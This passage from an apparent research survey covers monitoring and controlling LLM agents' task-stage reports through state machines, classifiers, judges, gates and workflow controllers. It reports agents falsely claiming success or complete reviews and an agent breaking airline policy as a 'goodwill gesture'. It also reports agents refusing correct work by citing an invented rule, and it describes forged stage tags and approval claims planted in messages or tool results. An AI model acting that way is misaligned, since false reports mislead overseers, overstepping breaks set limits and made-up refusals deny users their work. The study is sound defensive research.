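The resulting state machine has one state for each label plus a starting state. Across 12 public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states and took at most about a tenth of a second to build.

The merging makes stage reports harder to check. Suppose most runs of the meeting task go "ask, move, ask, notify". The machine merges the two questions, so it also accepts "ask, notify", which skips the move. It can't distinguish the question before the move, where READY is correct, from the one after it, where POST_OBS is correct. When Cho and colleagues altered real runs, their machines rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled sequences on the eight datasets tested, but only 61–98% of sequences with one step deleted. This matters because a run with a premature COMPLETED tends to be missing a step.

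Whether a run fits the machine is almost no help in predicting whether it will succeed. Cho and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. For example, if two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

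Fit alone predicted failed tasks with an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Adding details such as how often the agent visited each state and how unusual its moves were raised the AUROC to as much as 0.94, on τ²-bench telecom. However, a failed task doesn't always mean a wrong report, because an agent can report a failure honestly.

On runs of a coding agent, their live monitor had a slightly lower F1 score than flagging every run would have had (0.904 against 0.914), because 84.3% of the runs failed. The monitor found 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. It raised them after 32% of the run on average. A quarter of the way through a run, the machine's features ranked runs with an AUROC of 0.66.

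### Comparing the parts of a single call

*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 checks that IBM used on one of its own agents. The "stages" it compares are the prompt, input and output of a model call, not the stages of a task. One check uses text matching to find details that were dropped, changed or invented in the output. If the new meeting time were in the input, this check might catch the notices with the old one. Another uses a language model to judge whether the stated reasoning matches the action taken. It could flag an agent that reasons "the notices are still to do" and then writes COMPLETED.

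These checks flag many issues. Mulian and colleagues report detection rates of 64–88% and say that many of the issues, particularly minor ones, don't make the task fail. Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task can help find the ones that do. In 12 of 26 such pairs, the comparison explained the failure better than the failed run alone, and in the other 14 it explained it equally well.

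### False success in finished runs

Advani studied final claims in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. A text search sorted the failures by their closing message. Phrases like "Your refund has been processed" counted as false success, and phrases like "I'm unable to do that" counted as honest failure. Messages that matched both kinds of phrase or neither were ambiguous. The sorting matched a manual check in 91.5% of 200 cases.

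| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These figures are shares of failures; false successes made up about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked rather than check whether it had.

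Telecom may differ because the simulated customer can check the phone and contradict the agent. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain of its kind in the study and had just 15 false successes.

Agents in a second benchmark, AppWorld, write "success" or "fail" in a status field, which is closer to a stage report. In 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agents reported "success" 75.8% of the time. The models were older, such as GPT-4o, and Advani excluded two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish.

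### Judges and word counts

Advani then used five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether τ²-bench agents had completed their tasks. Across five prompts, the best AUROC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64. Giving the judge the full task specification didn't help. The judges relied too heavily on confident closing messages, and the best score came from a prompt that removed the closing message.

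A much simpler classifier reached 0.83. It gives each word or pair of words a higher weight when the term is frequent in one run and rare in the others, then learns which terms go with false success. The classifier seems to have learned more than the phrases used in the text search that produced its labels. Hiding the 30 most important ones barely changed its score, and in a random split of the data it did almost as well without the closing message.

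On AppWorld, a similar classifier reached 0.95 using only the sequence of tool calls. However, every run in that test had failed, and the classifier only had to tell agents that claimed success from those that admitted failure, which a program could do by reading the status field. The test therefore doesn't show that the classifier can tell a false "success" from a true one.

The classifier's advantage over judges is also smaller than one of the study's comparisons suggests. When each method flagged 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge would have found only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs. The AUROC scores don't depend on the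 proportion of false successes, so they are the fairer comparison, and they still favor the classifier.

Suppose 70 of 1,000 runs are false successes. At the classifier's published rates, flagging 100 runs would find about 50 of those false successes. A reviewer would also read about 50 good runs, and about 20 false successes would remain among the 900 unread runs.

A classifier also needs labeled examples from the domain where it will be used. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66–0.70 because they had learned the names, tools and phrases of one business. With 50–100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the score rose to 0.79–0.83. Even within a domain, part of the score came from recognizing tasks. One version scored 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and 0.83 when they didn't. A developer would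 therefore need new labels before using the calendar agent's classifier on a billing agent, and probably after a major change of model too.

### Checking each claim against the record

Newer judges can do much better when they compare individual claims with the log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* introduces FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report and look for evidence in the record of the work. The model is given a guide to common errors, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version. The baseline gave the same model the same records, but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

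| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| One-sentence request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector flagged, for example, an agent's claim that a page used "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button. It was sometimes too strict. In one case, it rejected the claim that an installation had created a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterward, but the study's annotators accepted the file's creation as a normal effect of the command.

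This shows that older judges' failure to assess a whole run is a weak guide to how well a current model can check one claim against its evidence. It doesn't refute Advani's result, because the models, tasks and measures all differ. But asking for evidence isn't enough by itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to match claims with logged actions. In a sample of 99 claims, it judged 67% supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. A developer should test any judge against human labels before relying on its alarms.

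### How often agents overclaim

The most direct test of overclaiming gives agents long but feasible work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of proofs. They determined automatically from the tool results which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the results contained even one line unique to it.

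Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so about 80% of the reports were misleading. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. These rates don't apply to agents in general, because the researchers designed the tasks to make thorough review difficult and tested no models from the GPT-6 generation.

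Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their users.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use. Among 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, the agent described its own work inaccurately in 22.58%. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of these episodes fell. The count excludes false reports that no developer noticed.

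The percentages in these studies have very different bases.

| Source | Base | Share with a false or misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | Failed airline and retail runs | 45% and 47% |
| Advani | Failed AppWorld runs with a status | 75.8% |
| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | 435 sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
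| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left a file unopened | 80.4% |

### Reports made during the task

These figures mostly describe what agents say when they deliver work, which can be reliable even when their mid-task stage reports are not. False success was rare in Advani's telecom runs, whereas Wang and colleagues found many mid-task errors in the same domain, though the two studies tested different models.

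The detection methods also won't necessarily work on live runs. Advani's classifiers learned from finished runs, but a live monitor has only the turns so far, and a reply in the middle of a task may contain no claim of success to check.

A stage tag is easier to check than prose. Smyth and colleagues used code to establish which files the agent had opened, but they needed a language model to decide what each final message claimed about coverage. A tag has a fixed form, so code can identify both the reported stage and the actual one and compare them on every turn, with very little computation. To find errors that these checks miss, a developer can have someone label a random sample of turns, including turns that passed every check.

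## Showing the agent its state, instructing it, or blocking wrong steps

A monitor that compares an agent's reports with a program's record usually finds an error after the agent has made it. The program can also use the record earlier, while the agent is choosing its next step, by showing the agent the record, telling it what to do, or blocking an action that contradicts the record. Zhang and colleagues, who drew the distinction between text-borne and owned state, compared these methods on the same tasks. In StageIF, Wang and colleagues found that stating the current stage in the prompt made little difference. Zhang and colleagues' results don't conflict with this finding because they scored what the agent did, not what it reported.

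### Steps, statuses and receipts

The tasks are projects such as buying equipment. A brief lists the steps, for example choosing a vendor or placing the order, and names the steps that must come before each one. The user then sends 44 messages that ask for steps out of order. Halfway through, the user cancels one step and relaxes a prerequisite.

Zhang and colleagues represent each project as a task-state machine with four parts: the steps, their prerequisites, the status of each step, and the finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered again. A program works out each status by taking the first line that applies:

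```
CANCELLED  the user has cancelled the step
DONE       a valid receipt for the step exists
BLOCKED    at least one prerequisite is not DONE
TODO       none of the above
```

In the meeting task, notifying the participants would be BLOCKED until the meeting had been moved, then TODO, then DONE. These statuses describe individual steps, while a StageIF stage describes the whole task.

The agent's receipt is a line such as `ref RC-4808/#W1941`. The first part is the step's completion code, which appears only in the brief. The second is the work order number from the user's current request, so a line copied from an earlier reply doesn't count.

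The status of the requested step determines the correct response, and each way of getting it wrong has a name.

| Requested step | Correct response | Error |
|---|---|---|
| TODO | Carry it out once | Omission |
| BLOCKED | Say what is missing | Premature execution |
| DONE | Confirm that it is done | Re-execution |
| DONE, and the user orders a repeat | Carry it out again | Refused redo |
| CANCELLED | Decline | Superseded execution |
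| Any | Carry out no other step | Unrequested execution |

Repeating a completed step can cause harm and be hard to notice. In a case from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated a checkout and left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Its messages passed a communication check because they correctly said that the purchase had earned 155 points.

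### Four conditions and a trap

Each project ran under four conditions:

- **Transcript only.** The agent has the brief and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist.** The program adds the exact status of every step to each user message.
- **Directive.** The program works out which step the user means and adds one line of instruction, such as "Execute it now."
- **Gate.** The agent receives the same directive, and the program also refuses receipts for steps that are CANCELLED, BLOCKED, or DONE with no order to repeat them.

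The checklist has the best information because it comes from the test's answer key. For the other two, the agent's own model compiles the record from the brief. On each turn, a separate call to the same model identifies the step the user is asking about.

Every run contains some traps, including two new requests for steps already finished. In one run, the agent had obtained an insurance certificate under work order #W1941. Five messages later, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance under a new number, #W7375. The user didn't ask for a repeat, and the brief said each step happens once, so the agent should only have confirmed that the certificate existed.

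| Condition | Reply to the trap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Wrote a receipt with the new number | Repeated the step |
| Checklist showing DONE | "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", then a new receipt | Repeated the step |
| Directive | Said that the work was complete under #W1941 | Correct |
| Gate | Cited the old receipt | Correct, with nothing to refuse |

To find out why agents fall into this trap, Zhang and colleagues took 248 such turns from Qwen3-235B's transcript-only runs, changed one thing at a time, and sampled eight replies to each version.

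| Change | Replies that repeated the step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Checklist added to the system prompt | 21% |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1% |
| Directive added to the system prompt | 9% |
| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply erased | 79% |

When the researchers took only the model's most likely reply to each unchanged turn, the model repeated the step 52 times. In 42 of those replies, it did not mention that the step was already done. It typically named the step, confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without checking whether the step was still needed.

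The smaller Qwen3.6-35B repeated the step in 47% of sampled replies, often after writing that the booking was already done and that it wouldn't repeat it. Much of this repetition seems to come from the receipt format. When the action was a tool call instead of a line of text, the model repeated the step only 2% of the time.

### What each condition achieved

A run is a strict success only if it contains none of the six errors. The table shows the share of strict successes on ten-step projects, and each figure is based on 128 runs. In the second results column, a receipt does not count as an error if the agent wrote it inside an explicit refusal, such as "cancelled, no action will be taken" followed by the code.

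| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Same runs, refusals excused | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gate | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The agents score lower on strict success than they would turn by turn, because one error in a run's 16 scored turns fails the whole run. With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B handled 91.0% of scored turns correctly.

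The 0.98 score with the gate reflects the program more than the model, because a script with no memory that tried to carry out every request scored 0.99 with the same gate. The directive is a better test of the agent because the agent can ignore it. On 15-step projects, Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85.4% of the directives not to act, Qwen3-235B obeyed 94.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all of them.

Not counting refusals as errors changes the gaps between the methods more than their ranking. The checklist gains 24 points, and its remaining gap to the directive is no longer statistically significant on ten-step projects. Whether receipts that accompany a refusal should count as errors depends on the runtime, since a program that acts on any valid code would carry out the step regardless of the surrounding sentence.

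A version with real tools avoids this ambiguity. Across 50 ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B scored 0.34 with the transcript, 0.62 with the checklist, 0.96 with the directive and 0.98 with the gate. So the directive's advantage over the checklist is probably real for this model. The gate's extra benefit is less certain, because it never blocked a call.

When Zhang and colleagues moved the directive from the user's message to the system prompt, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 0.84 to 0.39. With the gate, it still fell from 0.98 to 0.66, because blocking wrong steps doesn't make the agent carry out the right ones.

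Runs with directives used no more tokens than runs with the transcript alone, even with a generous allowance for the matcher's calls. The agent answered directives briefly, which kept the conversation short. Runs with the checklist used about a third more tokens because every copy of the checklist stayed in the conversation.

### Reasoning narrows the gap

With reasoning, the gap between the transcript and gate conditions shrank from 60 points to 15 on ten-step projects, and no two neighbouring conditions differed significantly. On 15-step projects with more prerequisites, the transcript scored 0.63, the checklist 0.88, the directive 0.95 and the gate 0.93. The reasoning and non-reasoning models are separately released versions of Qwen3-235B, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

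Reasoning worked reliably only when the brief said that each step happens once. In an earlier version of the test without that sentence, Qwen3-235B with reasoning scored 0.29 from the transcript. That version also had a slightly different order of requests, so DeepSeek V4 Pro provides a cleaner comparison. With reasoning, it succeeded in 16 of 32 runs without the sentence and in all 32 with it. Without reasoning, adding the sentence raised its successes only from 4 to 11. A developer should therefore state the rule in the brief before building anything to enforce it.

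Newer models may need less help than these did, but they can still fail to use facts they have in view. In *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six systems managed a simulated person's affairs for 60 days. For five of them, including Fable and Gemini, the researchers checked what each model could see before it missed a deadline. In 35.5% of failures, the key facts were still in the model's last input.

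### A record the agent writes itself

The agent scored higher with its own record, made up of unchecked status lines such as `LEDGER code DONE`, than with the accurate checklist. On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 0.70 with its own record and 0.55 with the checklist. On 15-step projects, the scores were 0.79 and 0.59.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent commits more to a status it writes than to one it reads. The trap tests and two tests of memory software offer some support. In the trap tests, the model relied heavily on its own earlier receipts. In the memory tests, adding the agent's most relevant past exchanges word for word raised success on ten-step projects from 0.38 to 0.67, while adding a memory system's prose summaries raised it only to 0.43, an increase that could be due to chance.

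Most of the record's advantage over the checklist may come from the agent citing fewer codes when it declined a request. Once refusals are excused, the lead falls to 2 points on ten-step projects (0.81 against 0.79) and 3 points on 15-step ones. Marking a step DONE also did not reliably stop the agent from repeating it. Of the 46 steps it repeated on the turn when the trap appeared, 44 were already marked DONE in its own record.

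An agent can also record a mistake and then follow it. In one OptionWorld run, a request was rejected and the agent recorded that it had to wait for another document, although the rejection included no such condition. The agent was still waiting for the document days later.

### Errors in the record and in the matching

A gate's reliability depends on the accuracy of its record. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly changing statuses and deleting prerequisites in the program's copy of that record during 15-step projects.

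| Average errors added per run | Strict success with the gate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 1.9 | 0.41 |
| 6.5 | 0.06 |

A false DONE did the most damage. It caused a failure in all 12 runs where it was the only error, whereas deleting one prerequisite caused none in 16 runs. The gate usually had nothing to block, because the agent followed the false "already DONE" and skipped the step. In the meeting task, a runtime that recorded a premature COMPLETED as true could stop the agent from ever sending the notices.

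The remedy is to keep the receipts in a separate log that nothing can overwrite. Recomputing the statuses from that log would have restored the correct decision at 409 of the 417 points where the added errors had changed it. However, receipts can't restore a deleted prerequisite.

Even accurate receipts can go out of date. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) combined a displayed record with a gate and updated the record only when the agent successfully looked something up. For three open models, success rose by 1.5 to 24.5 points on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. It fell by 4 to 14 points on telecom tasks, although the number of tasks solved in all four attempts rose for two of the three models. The drop may have occurred because the record lagged behind changes that customers made on their own phones.

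The matcher can choose the wrong step even when the record is correct. Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the users' requests, for example replacing "place the main equipment order" with "the major equipment acquisition". The matcher still chose the right step about 98% of the time, but this accuracy was too low.

| Condition | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.41 | 0.50 |
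| Checklist | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Directive | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Gate | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The first two rows suggest that the agent could understand the new wording by itself. But if the matcher picked a different step that was already finished, the directive marked the work as done, and the agent treated it as done. The directive lost its whole advantage over the checklist. When a request could have meant either of two available steps, the matcher chose neither. The agent behind the gate still picked one in 32 of 111 cases, which the gate allowed because both steps were permitted. Zhang and colleagues recommend displaying the step the program matched and asking the user when it finds no match.

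### Silent refusals and missing steps

A refusal can itself cause a false report. In the original design, the agent learned of a refusal only with the user's next message, after it had replied. In 70 of 86 refusals, Qwen3.6-35B's reply read as if the work was complete. When the program reported the refusal before the agent replied, none of 89 replies read that way, and task success didn't change.

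A gate also can't make an agent act. In 1,280 gated runs with Qwen3-235B, the agent omitted 68 steps it should have carried out. The record had wrongly marked 35 as BLOCKED. The agent used a wrong code or number for 16 and declined the other 17 despite an instruction to proceed. In nine of those refusals, all from the version with reasoning, the agent cited an invented rule that the project had ended.

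Omissions matter most when much of the work involves no action that a program could block. In telecom support, for example, the agent has to ask the customer to test a setting before suggesting the next one. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared two kinds of help for GPT 5.4 on these tasks. A check on each proposed change raised the share of tasks solved in all four attempts only from 0.193 to 0.202. A second model that named the next unmet step before each reply raised it to 0.614.

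Putting the workflow in the agent's own prompt helped much less than using an outside guide. On a set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.250 without help, 0.325 with the workflow in its prompt and 0.675 with the outside guide. But a guide that is itself a model can make mistakes. Kang and colleagues examined 18 failures and traced 10 to the guide handing the customer over too early.

### Airline rules

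Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on a benchmark they hadn't built, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's policy restricts cancellations, but the booking tool carries out any cancellation the agent requests. The agent's model turned the policy into 16 rules, which a program checked against the database before each change. Qwen3-235B attempted 50 tasks twice under each condition.

| Condition | Tasks passed | Runs with a wrong change | Rule-breaking changes made |
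|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.39 | 54% | 26 |
| Relevant state and rules shown | 0.52 | 38% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 0.49 | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 0.54 | 35% | 0 |

The gate's gain of 15 points has a confidence interval of 4 to 26. Showing the state did almost as well, so the main advantage of blocking here was that no rule-breaking change got through. With the overridable warning, the agent sometimes gave in to the customer. In one run it cancelled an ineligible booking as a "goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised it.

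The gate did not clearly help Qwen3.6-35B, which moved from 0.73 to 0.755. Without the gate, only 3.5% of its runs contained a change that the rules would have caught, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Its usual mistake was a wrong flight or payment within a permitted change, which the rules couldn't detect.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found similar gains on the same airline tasks with four hand-written rules. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for gpt-4o-mini, and a larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. It rose from 61.2% to 71.6% for gpt-5.2, but this test was not repeated. Each blocked step came with a reason, so some of the improvement may come from the explanation rather than the block.

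The rules varied widely in accuracy. In a check of past refusals, all 161 of the cancellation rule's refusals were correct, but only 2 of 42 were correct for a baggage rule. Even correct refusals didn't always lead the agent to complete the task. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. *Concordat* (2026), which also enforced the order of steps on airline tasks, eliminated violations of the rule that customers must confirm changes, but task success stayed about the same.

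### When the decision is a judgement

The gate did worst on PM-Bench, Liu and Gabriel's simulated week of delayed tasks. The hard part of this benchmark is recognizing when a task is due from a cue in a short description, a clock or another source that the agent has to look up. Finished tasks disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them. Zhang and colleagues tried one gate that refused any task the matcher hadn't identified as due, and another that refused only tasks recorded as finished or cancelled. The table gives the average F1 over four runs, where 1 is perfect.

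| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Record written by the agent | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate using the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate using the record's status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The checklist performed best or tied for best with both models. It also outperformed the agent's own record, the reverse of the earlier result. It listed the condition each task was waiting for, which cut Qwen3-235B's false alarms from 7.8 to 1.0 per run. It didn't prompt the agent to look up hidden information, so the agent still missed all 15 tasks that depended on a source other than the clock.

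With Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher recognized only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate that relied on it refused about 22 choices per run, including 17 correct ones, and the agent did worse than with no help. All of these runs repeat the same simulated week, so small differences between conditions may not hold elsewhere.

### When blocking pays

Blocking is worthwhile when the program's data can show that an action is wrong, the agent often attempts such actions, and the tool would otherwise carry them out. Reddy and colleagues added a gate to τ²-bench's retail tools, but those tools already refuse many forbidden changes, and success didn't improve.

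A high error rate alone doesn't justify a gate. On τ²-bench telecom, Qwen3-235B made a change outside the reference solution in 54% of runs, most often by turning on roaming. All of these changes were permitted, so a gate based only on status would not have blocked any of them.

A stricter gate can refuse any step the user hasn't asked for, but it depends on the matcher. In the projects with real tools, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes responded to a request for a blocked step by carrying out the missing prerequisites itself. The ordinary gate allowed this and scored 0.88, while the stricter one scored 0.96, though with 50 runs the difference could be chance. In the meeting task, the ordinary gate could stop the agent from notifying people before the move or notifying them twice, but only the stricter one could stop it from sending the notices before the user had asked for them.

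The program should check its record for defects before enforcing it, because a wrong refusal leaves a correct step undone. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple test for defects such as a missing completion code or two steps that each require the other. It flagged 56 of the 1,280 gated runs, including every run in which the record had wrongly blocked a step that the agent then omitted. They calculated that using only directives in the flagged runs would have avoided every refusal of correct work, with almost no change in overall success.

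## Workflow controllers that enforce stage order

The gates in the previous section block individual steps. A workflow controller also stores the current stage. The model can request a move to the next stage, but only the program can make it, so the program can reject a premature COMPLETED.

An early example is StateFlow, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024. Kang and colleagues describe it as a system that represents a task as a state machine and attaches prompts and tool calls to each state. Later systems differ mainly in what they check before moving to another state.

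### One request to change stage

Suppose the agent has moved the meeting but not sent the notices, and the model takes the work to be finished. A controller could handle this in six steps:

1. The model calls a tool that asks for a move to COMPLETED.
2. The controller looks up the current stage in its own record and finds POST_OBS.
3. It checks that its table permits a move from POST_OBS to COMPLETED.
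4. It checks the conditions for COMPLETED, which are a receipt for the move and a receipt for notices with the new time.
5. The second receipt is missing, so the stage stays at POST_OBS and the model gets an error: "No notices sent for Friday at 14:00."
6. The model sends the notices and asks again. The controller saves COMPLETED and ends the run.

When the controller rejects a request, the error should name the missing condition, because a refusal alone gives the model little information about what to fix. The number of retries also needs a limit.

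Some systems don't wait for a request. In *MetaAgent* (2025), each state has its own verifier, which reads the agent's output and picks the next state. If no state fits, the same agent continues from its last output. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) describes a program that checks the conditions under which each of the agent's skills would stop without finishing. If any of a skill's conditions holds, the program hides that skill before the model chooses. In the meeting task, the model wouldn't see the notification tool until the meeting had moved. This works only if the program and the skill apply the same conditions to up-to-date information.

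### Checking prerequisites

*FLOWAGENT* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) checks the agent before and after it decides. In the paper's main example, an agent books hospital appointments, and the developer lists the prerequisites of each action. For instance, the agent must look up open appointments before it can register one. Before each decision, the program tells the model which actions it can't take yet. Afterwards, it refuses any action whose prerequisites haven't been met and lets the model try again a limited number of times.

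Some replies have prerequisites too. If a user says "Just tell me the result of the appointment", the agent can't announce a result before it has called the booking tool. FlowAgent can therefore block premature actions and, if it recognizes the reply as an announcement, some false reports.

Shi and colleagues tested FlowAgent with simulated users on three sets of conversations, and another model judged whether the users got what they wanted. In some conversations, the users changed their request, skipped a step or gave an irrelevant answer. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates in percent. The "prompt only" columns give the best result from three ways of writing the workflow into the prompt.

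| Conversations | Prompt only | FlowAgent | Prompt only, with detours | FlowAgent, with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 62.5 | 67.7 | 18.2 | 32.0 |
| STAR | 40.2 | 42.8 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| SGD | 34.6 | 32.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

With cooperative users, the controller did slightly better than a prompt on two sets and slightly worse on the third. When users took detours, its success rate was nearly double the prompt's on all three. FlowAgent's success rate still fell by more than half on every set under detours, though Shi and colleagues call the decline slight.

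A further test with detours separated the effects of the two kinds of check. Removing only the refusals lowered scores by 1.6 points on the in-house set, 1.4 on STAR and 8.3 on SGD. Also removing the advance guidance, which tells the model what it can't do yet, lowered them by another 12.0, 8.3 and 0.6 points, respectively. The guidance mattered more than the refusals on the in-house set and STAR, but less on SGD.

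Prerequisites for tool calls, like gates, are less useful when much of the procedure is conversation. Kang and colleagues translated their telecom workflow into FlowAgent's notation and ran FlowAgent on the 40 telecom tasks from the previous section. It solved 35.0% of them in all four attempts, about half the share solved by PolicyGuide, their own external guide.

### Checking the work itself

A controller can also inspect what the model has produced. *UCAGENT* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides the testing of a chip design into 31 stages, such as listing the design's functions and writing tests for them. The model uses one tool to get the current task, another to check its work and a third, Complete, to request the next stage. Each stage has its own checker, and the workflow advances only when the work passes.

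In one workflow, the model labels every function that needs a test and must reuse those labels in later stages. A checker rejects the work if a label is missing or invented, and returns the specific errors. The program saves its progress after every stage so that an interrupted run can resume. It also saves the number of failed checks, which the developers used to decide which stages to split into smaller ones.

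UCAgent completed the whole process on four designs, and its tests exercised up to 98.5% of a design's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus took 40 to 180 minutes to test a design. On one of the four designs, a serial-port controller, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 67 checks while writing tests but still finished. An agent that decided for itself when to move on could have declared success after any of those failures. But the researchers didn't run UCAgent without its checkers, so the results don't show how often that would have happened.

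Inadequate work can pass a stage because the checkers partly compare it with the model's own list of conditions. GPT-5 always covered all the conditions it had listed, but it listed an average of 73 per design, compared with 137 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checkers also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Qwen3-Coder-Plus repeatedly got the expected result wrong for dividing the lowest negative integer by −1.

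The default workflow could not handle the largest design, which had 155,408 lines of code. People had to intervene, and the work then took up to eight hours.

### Checking changes to a shared record

When several agents share a task, one agent's false report can become another's starting point. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, don't let agents write to the shared record directly. An agent submits a patch, which is a list of proposed edits, and a program applies this rule:

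```
accept = the patch has a valid format
         AND this agent may edit these fields
         AND the patch applies to a copy of the record
         AND the edited copy fits the schema
         AND the edited copy obeys the task's other rules
```

If every condition holds, the program saves the whole patch. Otherwise, it leaves the record unchanged and logs the reason. A patch can also require that a value hasn't changed since the agent last read it. This prevents an agent that last read READY from overwriting the record after another agent has advanced it to POST_OBS. Only accepted changes can start the next agent.

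The researchers tested PatchBoard and two other systems on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. All three used the same model, and each was run 630 times.

| System | Runs that succeeded | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 30.8% | 368,300 |
| Flock | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| PatchBoard | 84.6% | 45,500 |

The LangGraph result comes from one setup the researchers built, with a supervisor and three helpers, so it is weak evidence about the framework in general. PatchBoard and Flock used about the same number of tokens per run (roughly 38,500 and 39,500), so PatchBoard used fewer tokens per success almost entirely because it succeeded more often.

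The checks explain only part of PatchBoard's success. The two largest drops came from removing the patches and their schema, and from removing a feature that shows each agent only a small part of the record.

The researchers also inserted 200 faults of each kind to see how many the systems accepted. They compared PatchBoard with a plain shared memory and with a shared JSON record.

| Fault | Plain memory | JSON record | PatchBoard |
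|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Edit without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

PatchBoard blocked all 600 structural and permission faults but let through 43% of the false claims. A patch that sets `notices_sent` to true can pass when nobody has sent any notices, just as a wrong stage tag can pass a schema check, so the program would still need to check for a receipt.

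### Text that claims an approval exists

Stage order also affects security when a later stage has more permissions. Suppose a manager has to approve any change to the meeting. A user could write "My manager approved this yesterday", or paste `<stage>READY</stage>` into a message. The calendar tool could also return an invitation with the same tag in its description. A runtime that searched the whole conversation for the latest tag would accept either tag.

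Searching only the model's replies is safer, but the model might still quote the forged tag or write its own tag based on the claim. The program should therefore treat the model's tag only as a request and check for the approval in a record that neither the user nor the agent can edit.

PolicyGuide similarly accepts facts and eligibility only if a tool result confirms them, but it can take a user's choices and consent from the user's messages. The first two rows below follow this rule, and the other two extend it to stage tags.

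| Source | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The user's message | The user's own choices and consent |
| A status field that a trusted tool fills in | The fact that the field records |
| Free text inside a tool result, such as an email or a meeting description | Nothing about the stage |
| The model's stage tag | A request to change stage |

Under this rule, "Yes, send the notices" can authorize sending the notices, but a user's statement about the manager can't replace the manager's approval. An approval record should also identify the change it covers.

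### Benign and manipulative users

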